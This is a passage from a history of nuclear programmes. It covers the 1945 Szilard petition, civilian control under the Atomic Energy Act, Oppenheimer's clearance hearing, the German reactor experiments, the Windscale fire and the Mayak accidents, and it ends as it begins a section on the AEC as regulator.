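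The final text is dated 17 July, the day after Trinity. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its peace terms in detail and Japan had refused them. If both conditions were met, Truman was still to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people at the Met Lab signed, including Szilard, Eugene Wigner, an assistant director and the head of the biology division. Many of the others were research assistants and junior chemists. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee signed, Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson.

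The petition had less success elsewhere. At Oak Ridge it spread quickly until the Army stopped it on the ground that it implied that a usable weapon existed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). At Los Alamos, Edward Teller decided not to circulate it after Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business exerting that kind of political pressure. Oppenheimer had himself advised the government on the bomb's use a month earlier, though at its request.

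General Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves through Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

Groves was also looking for grounds to act against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* records that, while the petition was still circulating, he wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, to find out whether Szilard had revealed secrets to the British. He found nothing he could use. Other signers were more vulnerable. Officials later drew up lists that marked each of them as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who edited the online text of Szilard's petition, infers that the lists were used for retaliation. His inference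 is plausible but unproven. Few signers continued in weapons work, although some stayed away for moral reasons.

Compton also wanted to know what the rest of the laboratory thought. At his suggestion Farrington Daniels, who had just succeeded Stearns as director, held a secret ballot in July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Choice | Votes | Share |
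|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese present, then another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

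So 108 of the 150 wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use. But the ballot did not define a "military demonstration in Japan". If it meant an attack on a naval base or a small city, 92 voters were willing to drop at least one bomb on Japan.

These disputes were about using a weapon, not about making reactors or tests safer, so they are poor evidence of how the Army treated warnings about accidents. The Army had listened to Segrè about the uranium at Oak Ridge because he was helping to protect a plant it needed, whereas Szilard was objecting to the purpose of the whole project. The disputes do reveal a weakness in the official route, which ran through Groves, whose plans the petitioners opposed. He could defeat the petition by holding on to it, and the secrecy rules prevented Szilard from going to Congress or a newspaper instead. A scientist with an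 unwelcome warning about safety would have had to use the same route.

### Civilian control and a stricter secrecy law

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak publicly about atomic policy, and they had more success. The Interim Committee had drafted legislation to create a nine-member commission with a strong military presence and much the same powers as the Manhattan Project. On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the resulting May–Johnson bill quickly. Gosling reports that Groves, Bush and Conant testified in favour. Lawrence and Fermi found the bill acceptable, as did Oppenheimer, with some misgivings.

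Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge objected to the bill. They had tolerated military control of research during the war and expected it to end. They particularly disliked the penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking security rules. Groups from the laboratories lobbied in Washington and formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. Their campaign slowed the bill, a senator held it up with a parliamentary manoeuvre, and Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute with full-time commissioners and civilian custody of the weapons. Groves opposed both provisions and thought the security rules in McMahon's bill were too weak.

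While Congress debated the Manhattan District's future, the Army could still censor what its opponents published. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked permission to publish it in support of McMahon's bill. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the Manhattan District required eight changes. Some may have protected technical information, such as American interest in thorium. But the censors also removed purely political passages, including a warning that a surprise attack could destroy the chances of international agreement. They blacked out a sentence that expressed fear that other nations would see the United States as a "nascent Germany".

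Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act. The campaign had won a commission of five full-time civilians, the AEC. But the Act also gave the state ownership of fissionable material and a legal monopoly on producing it. Data about making weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power became automatically secret as "Restricted Data", even if the person who discovered them had never worked for the government.

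Congress had tightened these rules after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. It renamed the section "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and made death the maximum penalty for passing on data with intent to injure the United States. The scientists had defeated a bill with a ten-year sentence, but the law that passed instead was harsher, though it put a civilian agency in charge.

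In the Act's statement of purposes, the US Congress made the sharing of information on industrial uses of atomic energy depend on "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive use. Those safeguards were never put in place. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which drew heavily on Oppenheimer's ideas and would have given an international authority power over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first and refused to give up its veto at the United Nations, while the United States wanted controls before it gave up any weapons. By early 1947 the plan had failed, and so had the attempt to establish international control, which Franck's group had wanted most.

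### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

Several founders returned as official advisers. Oppenheimer chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee, and Conant, Fermi and Seaborg were members. After the Soviet test of August 1949, the AEC asked the committee whether to start a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb. This weapon uses a fission bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until they fuse, and its power has no natural upper limit. Teller had been promoting the idea since 1942, but nobody yet had a workable design.

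The committee met at the end of October. The eight members present thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but they unanimously advised against it. They recommended building more fission weapons instead, including small ones for the battlefield. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought the United States should never make a hydrogen bomb. They feared that it could become a weapon of genocide and that the fallout from even a few might have global effects. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi also condemned it on moral grounds, but they wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Seaborg, who was abroad, had written that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

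This advice was much closer to a safety decision than the 1945 petition, because the committee was asking whether to create a danger at all. It also reached the President. The AEC's commissioners divided three to two against a crash programme, and Truman asked the Secretaries of State and Defense and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. The final meeting, on 31 January 1950, lasted about seven minutes. Lilienthal explained his doubts, but the military chiefs wanted the bomb. Truman reportedly asked whether the Russians could build one. He was told that they could, and he ordered the work to continue.

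The committee was right to doubt the existing design, which later calculations showed would not work. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, and Oppenheimer accepted that the project should proceed. The United States tested the new design in November 1952. By January 1950 the government had not tried to find out whether an American pledge would stop the Soviet Union, and no one can know now whether it would have. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later thought that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

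### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the AEC. In November 1953 a former congressional aide, William Borden, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who had wanted a crash programme in 1949, now chaired the AEC. Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition, was its general manager and signed the charges against Oppenheimer.

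Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives before and during the war. Groves had known about many of these ties when he insisted on employing Oppenheimer. A more serious charge concerned a lie Oppenheimer told security officers in 1943 about a friend's suggestion that he pass information to the Soviet Union. Other charges were that he had continued to oppose the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

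A three-man board heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Its members had read FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI had been listening to his conversations with those lawyers. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June, a day before his contract was due to expire, the AEC agreed by four votes to one. The majority based its decision on his character and associations and said his opinions about the bomb had played no part. Henry Smyth, the physicist who had written the wartime project's official history, dissented.

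Bush had told the board that it seemed to be trying a man for holding strong opinions. Critics have since argued similarly that the hearing silenced technical advice. An adviser who opposes a weapon must now consider that officials may later treat the advice as a sign of disloyalty, and can most easily avoid that risk by being vague. The government also lost an unusually experienced adviser. These effects could matter as much for safety as for weapons policy, because experts who give unwelcome advice about a reactor also need a clearance to see the evidence.

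The main reply is that elected officials are entitled to overrule their advisers. Scientists are not accountable to voters, and the Scientific Panel had disclaimed special competence in politics in 1945. This is a good defence of Truman, who heard the committee's advice, rejected it and left its members in place, but it does not justify using that advice as evidence against one member, Oppenheimer, four years later. A better defence of the AEC is that nobody has a right to a clearance and that Oppenheimer admitted lying to security officers. But he had already admitted the lie to the FBI in 1946, the AEC had that file when it cleared him in 1947, and his critics moved against him only after the hydrogen bomb dispute.

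It is hard to know how many other scientists became more cautious, because withheld advice leaves no record, but not all of them fell silent. Rabi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in stronger moral terms than Oppenheimer, succeeded him as the committee's chairman and kept the post after the hearing. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm voided the 1954 decision because the AEC had broken its own rules.

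### What became of the wartime bodies

The OSRD, which had first brought the research under central direction, closed at the end of 1947. In 1944 a committee under Richard Tolman had proposed a peacetime version of it to manage nuclear research, but Congress gave that work to the AEC.

The laboratories lasted much longer. The Met Lab became Argonne National Laboratory in July 1946, and the University of Chicago continued to run it under contract. The University of California remained the sole manager of Los Alamos until 2006. Both laboratories passed to the AEC, which kept Los Alamos mainly for weapons development, as the Physics History Network notes. The universities still employed the scientists, but the AEC decided what the laboratories were for.

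Some of the Chicago dissenters also created their own organisation, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which essentially grew out of Franck's committee. It began publishing in 1945, and Rabinowitch edited it until he died in 1973. Its writers could criticise the government without the AEC's permission, as long as they avoided restricted data.

The government had more trouble doing without Du Pont, which had left Hanford in 1946. In 1950 the AEC needed new reactors to make materials for hydrogen bombs and asked the company to come back. Du Pont's president, Crawford Greenewalt, had managed its technical work on the wartime reactors. He wanted a letter from Truman confirming that the new project was urgent, and Truman wrote one. Du Pont built the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, again for a fee of one dollar, and ran it until 1989.

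## Nuclear programmes in Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union, 1939–1959

Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all worked on nuclear reactors between 1939 and 1959. In each country scientists began the work, and officials outside the laboratories later gained the final say over it. The physics was the same but the political systems differed greatly, so comparing the three helps separate the effects of state control in general from those of a particular kind of state.

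### The German Army takes half an institute

The German government learned about fission from academics who volunteered the information. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, describes two separate approaches to the government in April 1939. A physicist at Göttingen wrote to the education ministry. Abraham Esau, who was responsible for physics there, called a conference and began to collect uranium. The chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the War Office. Around the outbreak of war, Army Ordnance, the Army's weapons department, told Esau to stop and took his uranium.

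Army Ordnance wanted to centralise the research at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. It negotiated with the institute's parent society for five months and seized half of the institute on 17 January 1940, according to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023). The director, the Dutch Nobel laureate Peter Debye, refused to become a German citizen, so he had to leave and went to the United States. Debye had helped the physicist Lise Meitner escape from Germany in 1938, a few months before she helped explain fission (Hoffmann, 2006, *Peter Debye (1884–1966). Ein Dossier*).

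Kurt Diebner, an Army physicist, became acting director. The staff thought little of him as a scientist, and one of them, Karl Wirtz, said, "We have Nazis in the institute". To placate them, the Army brought in Werner Heisenberg, a theoretical physicist at Leipzig, as an adviser. Heisenberg soon set the direction of the research, so the Army gained little control over the work even though it had taken over the building.

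The German project employed fewer than a hundred people across 22 institutes. Popp and de Klerk put its cost at about 10 million marks, a thousandth of what the United States spent. The Army's control of the institute did not protect its staff from military service, and ten of the younger employees received call-up orders in 1941.

That December, with the war in the Soviet Union going badly, Army Ordnance decided to concentrate on weapons that could be ready within about nine months. It handed uranium research back to the civilian Reich Research Council and returned the institute in June 1942, with Heisenberg as director. The Army had controlled the institute for less than two and a half years, and gave it up because it no longer expected a useful weapon in time.

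### The Leipzig fire and the cadmium block

Heisenberg's colleague Robert Döpel ran the reactor experiments at the University of Leipzig with his wife Klara, a lawyer, and one technician. He surrounded uranium with heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Some of the uranium was a fine powder that can catch fire by itself. In December 1941 the powder caught fire and destroyed one of the assemblies.

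Döpel used powder again the following spring. He packed about three-quarters of a ton of it, with 140 kilograms of heavy water, into an aluminium sphere about 80 centimetres wide, which he sank in a tank of ordinary water. More neutrons reached the surface than the source at the centre supplied, the best result so far. On 23 June 1942 hydrogen from the water exploded. *Press coverage of the Society and its activities*, a web page on nuclear history, describes flames six metres high and the destruction of the building. Heisenberg and Döpel barely escaped injury, and Döpel then recommended solid uranium for all future experiments.

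The fire was chemical, and the assembly had never sustained a chain reaction, although people sometimes call this the first nuclear reactor accident. Two university physicists had repeated an experiment with a material that had already caught fire six months before, and military haste was not to blame. Like the jet engineers at Power Jets, they were at least risking mainly their own lives.

Heisenberg also misjudged the nuclear danger. The German assemblies had no control rods, which Reed finds startling. Heisenberg believed that a reactor would stabilise itself at about 800 degrees Celsius, because hot uranium would absorb more neutrons without splitting. Reed argues that Heisenberg misunderstood how reactors behave. Even if he had been right, his vessels would have melted first, because they were made of aluminium or a magnesium alloy, which melt at around 650 degrees.

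The last German experiment took place in early 1945 in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, in the south-west. The physicists hung 664 uranium cubes on wires in a tank and pumped in heavy water while they watched the neutron count. They had few instruments and could stop a runaway reaction only by throwing in a block of cadmium. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had used several sets of rods and a team with cadmium solution for the same purpose more than two years earlier.

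The Haigerloch reactor did not reach criticality. Italian engineers calculated in 2009 that each neutron would have led on average to only about 0.85 in the next generation. One neutron from the source would then produce, over all generations,

1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7 neutrons

and the reaction would die out without the source. The physicists thought that they needed an assembly about 50 per cent larger. Their shortage of uranium and heavy water therefore protected them better than the cadmium did.

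Popp and de Klerk offer a more flattering explanation, that the scientists deliberately avoided building a working reactor because success might have made Nazi leaders interested in a bomb. If so, leaving out control rods was less careless than it looks. Wirtz later claimed that the physicists had meant the last assembly in Berlin to stay below criticality. But this interpretation relies heavily on what the scientists failed to do, and after the war they had good reason to describe failure as restraint. Reed calls their moral explanation self-serving. The cadmium block also suggests that somebody at Haigerloch thought the reaction might go out of control.

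### Imperial Chemical Industries and Tube Alloys

British bomb research also began in universities. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235. In response, the government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to investigate, and its members directed research at Birmingham, Liverpool, Cambridge and Oxford. Frisch and Peierls were officially enemy aliens, so they could not join the committee at first.

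The committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Reed credits most of the text to James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron. The scientists hoped the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, which was much too optimistic for a country under air attack.

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), Britain's largest chemical company, was already helping with the research and wanted to lead the development of atomic power, but the government's advisers thought the subject too important to leave to a private company. In the autumn of 1941 ministers created a government directorate with the deliberately meaningless name Tube Alloys, under Sir John Anderson, a member of the War Cabinet. They chose Wallace Akers, ICI's research director, to run it, with Michael Perrin, also of ICI, as his deputy.

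So ICI lost the final say but supplied the managers. Some academic scientists resented this. Mark Oliphant, head of physics at Birmingham, complained that the government had put commercial people who knew no nuclear physics in charge. American officials suspected that Akers wanted to help ICI's business after the war, and this contributed to their decision to restrict the exchange of information in early 1943. The known arguments over Tube Alloys were about money, competence and national control. The risk of accidents seems to have played little part, as with the American transfers of 1918 and 1942.

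Many of the British scientists spent the rest of the war on the project in North America. But the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most cooperation, and in January 1947 a few ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. The Ministry of Supply took charge. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, designed the weapon, and Christopher Hinton, a former ICI engineer, built the factories. The physicist John Cockcroft ran the research laboratory at Harwell. All three worked for the state, and no private company stood to lose its contract or reputation over a bad reactor.

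### Air cooling and Cockcroft's filters

Hinton's engineers first considered water cooling, as at Hanford. Water absorbs neutrons, so if the water supply to a reactor like Hanford's failed, the chain reaction would speed up just as the fuel lost its cooling. The engineers wanted a very isolated site for such a reactor, and Britain had few. They chose air cooling instead, which let them build at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England.

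Each of the two Windscale reactors, or piles, was a large block of graphite with horizontal channels for uranium fuel in aluminium cans. Fans blew air through the channels and up a chimney about 120 metres tall. Air cooling removed the danger of losing cooling water, but it created two others. The air went straight from the fuel to the atmosphere, so a burst can would release radioactive material over the countryside. If the uranium or graphite caught fire, the fans would feed the flames.

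Cockcroft dealt with part of the first problem by insisting on filters, which engineers called "Cockcroft's Folly", after hearing in the United States about radioactive particles near the Oak Ridge reactor. The chimneys were already going up, so the builders had to install the filters at the top, which was expensive and awkward.

The first pile started in October 1950 and the second in June 1951. Before startup, the staff found that the reactor would have fewer spare neutrons than expected. They trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans because the metal absorbed neutrons. Du Pont had dealt with a similar shortage at Hanford by filling its spare channels.

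A greater change came in the mid-1950s, when the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb and wanted to test one before an international ban could prevent it. It needed tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The pile had been designed to make plutonium, but workers began loading it with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, in which neutrons produced tritium. Both metals burn easily. The lithium also absorbed neutrons, so the operators needed slightly enriched uranium to keep the reaction going. These changes reduced the reactor's safety margins.

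### Heating the graphite

The displaced atoms that had made Hanford's graphite swell also store energy, which they release as heat if they all return to their positions at once. The air-cooled Windscale piles ran cooler than Hanford's reactors, so fewer atoms returned gradually and more energy built up. In 1952 the staff noticed unexplained temperature rises while a pile was shut down.

After that, the operators periodically released the energy on purpose. They turned off the main fans and ran the reactor at low power until the graphite began to heat itself, then shut down the chain reaction and let the warming spread through the block. The procedure had worked before, though some pockets of graphite were getting harder to heat. The operating manual had no proper section on these releases. The thermometers were placed for ordinary running, and the hottest spots during a release could be elsewhere.

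On the evening of 7 October 1957 the operators began heating Pile No. 1. The next morning many readings were falling, so they concluded that the release of stored energy was dying out and applied nuclear heat again. Parts of the graphite were probably still warming. The extra heat seems to have burst at least one can, and the metal inside began to burn slowly.

Nobody realised this for about two days. On 10 October, when the temperature kept rising and instruments detected radioactivity in the chimney, the operators blew in air to cool the pile, which made the fire worse. That afternoon men opened a plug in the face of the reactor and saw red-hot fuel.

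Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, had been at home caring for his family, who had influenza. Before leaving for the site, he reportedly told them to stay indoors and keep the windows closed. Other people living near Windscale were not given this advice that day. Tuohy climbed to the top of the reactor several times to look at the fire, while his men pushed fuel out of the surrounding channels to stop it spreading. They tried to put the fire out with carbon dioxide, but it had no effect.

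They then considered water, which could react with the hot metal to produce hydrogen, as it had at Leipzig. They used it on the morning of 11 October because they had no better option left. The fire began to subside only when Tuohy also had the air supply cut off.

It is unclear how far the tritium programme was to blame for the fire. Investigators thought that a uranium can had most likely failed first, though they could not rule out one of the lithium cartridges. Military demand made the pile more dangerous and encouraged the managers to keep it running. But the poor instruments and missing instructions could have caused a fire even in a pile that made only plutonium.

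### Iodine, milk and cancer

*Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) gives the release of radioactive iodine in Britain's worst nuclear accident as 1,800 terabecquerels, or about 49,000 curies. That is four to six times the release in Hanford's Green Run, depending on which estimate of the Green Run one uses, but only about a fourteenth of what the American plant released in normal operations between 1944 and 1947.

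Cockcroft's filters, called a folly until the fire, trapped some of the radioactive dust, though estimates of how much vary. They stopped little of the iodine, much of which escaped as a gas.

By 1957 scientists knew that milk was the main danger to children, something their American colleagues had not known in 1949. They worked out an emergency limit for iodine in milk to keep the dose to a child's thyroid below 200 milligrays (20 rads). The authorities then banned milk from the affected farms. The ban lasted about six weeks along the worst-affected part of the coast, and farmers and dairies poured away about three million litres.

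The ban worked fairly well. Scientists measured iodine in the thyroids of 125 people who lived downwind, including 29 children. McNally and colleagues report that children typically received doses of a few tens of milligrays, with a maximum of 160 milligrays. Some unmeasured children may have received up to 360 milligrays.

An early estimate was that the iodine might eventually cause about 60 cases of thyroid cancer, roughly eight of them among people who had lived in the affected parts of Cumbria. More recent assumptions about risk would raise both numbers by a third. Other radioactive materials also escaped, especially polonium, which the pile was making for bomb triggers. One estimate of deaths from all cancers caused by the release is around 100.

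McNally and colleagues looked for the thyroid cancers directly, following 56,086 people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958 and counting cases from 1981 to 2020. Among the 4,709 born in the two more contaminated areas, they found five cases, compared with about seven expected at the rate in the rest of Cumbria. Because this group was small, the estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a quarter of the normal rate to about one and a half times it. The study makes a large local increase unlikely but cannot exclude a small one.

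### Penney's inquiry and the new inspectorate

By the time of the fire, Windscale belonged to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a state corporation that had taken over the programme in 1954. Its chairman asked Penney to lead the inquiry. Penney had a reputation for honesty, but he also ran the Authority's weapons work, which used Windscale's products. His committee heard evidence in private at the site and finished within about two weeks of the fire.

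The committee, led by one of the organisation's own senior people, concluded that the second heating had come too soon and been too rapid. Its report also frankly criticised the instruments and the organisation, and praised the men who had put out the fire.

The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, refused to publish Penney's report. He was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear weapons information again, and he feared American opponents would use the findings against him. In November he published a shorter account, which acknowledged weak organisation and poor instruments but also mentioned faults of judgement by the staff. Men at Windscale felt he had blamed them for a disaster they had fought bravely. The full report became public in January 1988.

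Macmillan may have been right about American opinion. Congress changed the law in 1958, and Britain and the United States signed a new agreement that July. But the missing details would also have helped outsiders judge whether the Authority was fit to run reactors, and Macmillan had put the needs of the weapons programme ahead of theirs.

The government asked Sir Alexander Fleck, the chairman of ICI, to lead further reviews and advise on how to organise atomic energy. Sixteen years earlier, ministers had decided not to put ICI in charge of it. Fleck's committee found that the Authority was short of experienced staff, and the Authority strengthened its own safety organisation.

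Parliament went further with the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act of 1959. Operating a commercial reactor now required a licence from the Minister of Power, whose inspectors could examine the design and attach conditions. The operator also had to arrange insurance or other cover for claims of up to £5 million. This requirement restored an outside check that the American plants had lost during the war, when secrecy prevented Du Pont from buying ordinary insurance.

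The Act did not apply to the Atomic Energy Authority or to government departments, so the new inspectors had no power over Windscale, the site whose fire had led to their appointment. Windscale came under licensing only in 1971, when a state-owned company took it over, and the Authority's remaining sites did so only in 1990.

The exemption was reasonable in one respect, because the Authority employed most of the people in Britain who understood reactors, and outside inspectors might have known less than the engineers they inspected. Since 1954 the law had also required the Authority to prevent its radiation from harming anyone, but a legal duty helps most after an accident, when someone can sue. Before the fire, nobody outside the Authority had the right to read the operating manual and ask why the heating procedure was missing. Oversight of the licensed reactors was not entirely independent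 either, since the Minister of Power was also responsible for expanding the electricity supply.

### Beria takes charge of the Soviet bomb

American secrecy helped to start the Soviet programme. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He guessed that the research had become secret because of its military use, and wrote to Stalin. The voluntary censorship that Gregory Breit had organised may still have kept results from Germany.

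In 1943 the Soviet government set up Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow under Igor Kurchatov. The laboratory was part of the Academy of Sciences, so the state did not have to take the project from a private owner. The main transfer of power came on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, when a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, took control of the project from scientists and civilian officials.

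Beria could supply intelligence and labour that the scientists lacked. His network had agents in the American project and controlled hundreds of thousands of prisoners, who built many of the new plants. The SS had brought similar advantages to the German rocket programme.

The committee included only two physicists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in October and November 1945 to complain about Beria, whom he compared to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He objected to Beria's contempt for scientists and asked to leave the committee. He also thought the Soviet Union should look for its own, cheaper method instead of copying the Americans. His complaints took unusual courage, but they were about management rather than the risk of an accident.

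Stalin let Kapitsa leave the committee that December. In August 1946 Kapitsa lost the directorship of the institute he had founded, and he spent years doing experiments at his country house. Stalin apparently prevented Beria from arresting him. Kapitsa got his institute back in 1955, after Stalin had died and Beria's rivals had shot Beria. Less famous people had less protection. In 1949 and 1950 the police arrested a group of geologists in Siberia for supposedly hiding mineral deposits, including uranium, and a secret court sentenced them to between 10 and 25 years in camps. The government cleared them in 1954. Any engineer who knew of such cases would have hesitated to report that a schedule was unsafe.

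Kurchatov stayed in charge of the science. On 25 December 1946 his group started the first Soviet reactor at Laboratory No. 2, using about 400 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium. Like Arthur Compton in Chicago, Kurchatov ran his first chain reaction in a major city without consulting its residents.

### The workers at Mayak

The Soviet counterpart of Hanford, now called Mayak, opened in the southern Urals in 1948. Its first reactor soon had trouble with damaged fuel. In early 1949 workers unloaded the reactor and sorted tens of thousands of uranium slugs to reuse the sound ones, because uranium was scarce and making new fuel would have delayed the bomb. Like the officials aboard R101, Kurchatov reportedly shared the danger of an unsafe decision, joining in the sorting and receiving a large dose.

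Researchers have since reconstructed the doses. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* gives an average career dose of 0.43 grays, or 43 rads, of gamma radiation for 22,377 Mayak workers. Its risk calculation excludes 43 of them who had acute radiation sickness after brief, intense exposures. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that the average external dose at Mayak was larger than among the Japanese atomic bomb survivors in the main long-term study, and much larger than at Hanford.

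These averages also include people who started work after conditions had improved. *Risk of stomach cancer incidence in a cohort of Mayak PA workers* identifies 1948 to 1958 as the worst period and gives the highest individual stomach dose as more than 7 grays. In the worst years, the average worker in some parts of the plant received around 100 rems a year.

There was a good deal of ignorance at Mayak, but it does not fully explain the high doses. The Soviet limit in 1948 was practically the same as the American wartime limit, about 30 rems a year, and the average worker in the worst areas received roughly three times that. Mayak issued film badges from the start, so its managers could see that people were exceeding the limit. Doctors got some of the sick workers moved to cleaner jobs, but they could not stop production.

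The Soviet plant was slower to measure plutonium inside workers' bodies than Los Alamos, which was testing urine in 1945. According to *Radiation Risks of Leukemia, Lymphoma and Multiple Myeloma Incidence*, systematic urine tests at the Soviet plant began only in the early 1970s, and researchers have plutonium doses for just 38 per cent of the 16,995 people who worked in the two kinds of plant that handled it. The American workers were better protected, but the method used to test them relied partly on plutonium injections into patients who had not given proper consent.

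### The Techa river and the 1957 explosion

Hanford kept its most radioactive liquid waste in steel tanks. Mayak did not have enough tanks, and from 1949 its managers released waste into the Techa, a small river. About 2.75 million curies had gone into it by 1956, most of it in 1950 and 1951. Villagers drank from the river, watered their animals there and cut hay in the meadows it flooded.

Nobody warned the villagers along the river about the contamination. Officials surveyed the river in 1951, found severe contamination and began sending the worst waste to a lake instead. They dug wells, banned people from parts of the river, and over the following years moved about 7,500 people, usually without telling them the real reason. Because the plant was secret, a village doctor, like Edward Nevin's doctors in San Francisco, could not have known what to look for.

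Mayak stored its most radioactive waste in tanks that needed constant cooling. The cooling failed in one tank, and the instruments did not alert anyone in time. The liquid evaporated, leaving a dry, chemically explosive mixture of salts. On 29 September 1957, eleven days before the Windscale fire was discovered, the mixture exploded and threw off the tank's concrete lid, which weighed about 160 tonnes. About 20 million curies of radioactivity escaped. Most of it fell near the tank, but about a tenth drifted north-east for hundreds of kilometres.

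Officials moved about 1,100 people from the nearest villages within roughly ten days. They eventually moved some 10,000, but the last were not moved for well over a year, and many ate contaminated food for part of that time. A local newspaper explained the strange light in the sky as the northern lights.

The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in a British magazine in 1976. Sir John Hill, the chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish. The US Central Intelligence Agency had known about some kind of accident for years but had not disclosed it. The Soviet government admitted the explosion in 1989.

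### What changed with the political system

The programmes differed most in how the authorities treated people who were in danger or who complained. British officials banned contaminated milk within days and paid the farmers for it. Soviet villagers drank from the Techa river for about two years before anyone acted. Oliphant complained about Akers and kept his career, but Kapitsa lost his institute and the geologists went to prison.

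The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the war, much of its industry was in ruins, and its main rival already had the bomb. That poverty and fear help to explain the shortage of waste tanks and the hurry to reuse fuel. They explain much less about the failure to warn villagers, because telling them to use other water would have cost very little compared with a reactor. The Americans, also in a hurry, had not warned the families near the Trinity test either, which suggests that secrecy caused part of the harm under both systems.

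Secrecy about the causes lasted almost equally long in a democracy and a dictatorship. Penney's report stayed closed for 30 years, the Green Run remained secret for about 37, and the Soviet government concealed the Mayak explosion for 32. But the British public knew about the fire at once, and Parliament passed a licensing law within two years. The Soviet Union did not create a separate state committee to supervise nuclear power safety until 1983. Publicity about an accident, even without a full explanation, seems to have been enough to produce some reform.

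In all the plutonium programmes, the organisation that needed the material also decided how much risk to take. The Atomic Energy Authority ran Windscale and investigated its own fire, much as the American AEC set Hanford's safety standards and agreed to the Green Run. Beria's committee had the same combination of powers, with fewer restraints. Germany was different because its leaders lost interest, leaving the physicists to govern themselves for much of the war. The physicists had two fires and worked without control rods, but did little harm to the public, mainly because they had so little uranium.

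Cockcroft's filters are the best example of a precaution that one person forced on a state programme before an accident. Cockcroft was a famous physicist who ran the country's main atomic laboratory, and the engineers built the filters even though they laughed at them. No regulation required the filters and no inspectorate backed him, so a junior scientist with the same worry about the chimneys would probably have lost the argument.

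## The Atomic Energy Commission as builder and regulator, 1947–1975

From 1947 the AEC made the material for American nuclear weapons, tested them, and decided how much risk this work could impose on other people. At first it regulated hardly anyone except its own contractors, because the 1946 Act had given it a monopoly. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. The AEC's dual mandate, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, was now to encourage the use of nuclear power and to regulate its safety.

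According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), Congress did not create a separate regulator because there were too few experts to staff two agencies and because a separate regulator might have hindered the development of a very young technology. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, worried in 1955 that the benefits of atomic energy would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the AEC, also pressed it for simple rules and quick licences. The safety review staff that the AEC moved into its new licensing division in 1955 consisted of a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries.

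### Edward Teller's committee

The AEC began seeking outside advice on safety well before it had any private reactors to license. In June 1947 it set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee of prominent experts, which Edward Teller chaired for its first six years. A later chairman, McCullough, compared running a reactor to making explosives and a virulent poison under the same roof.

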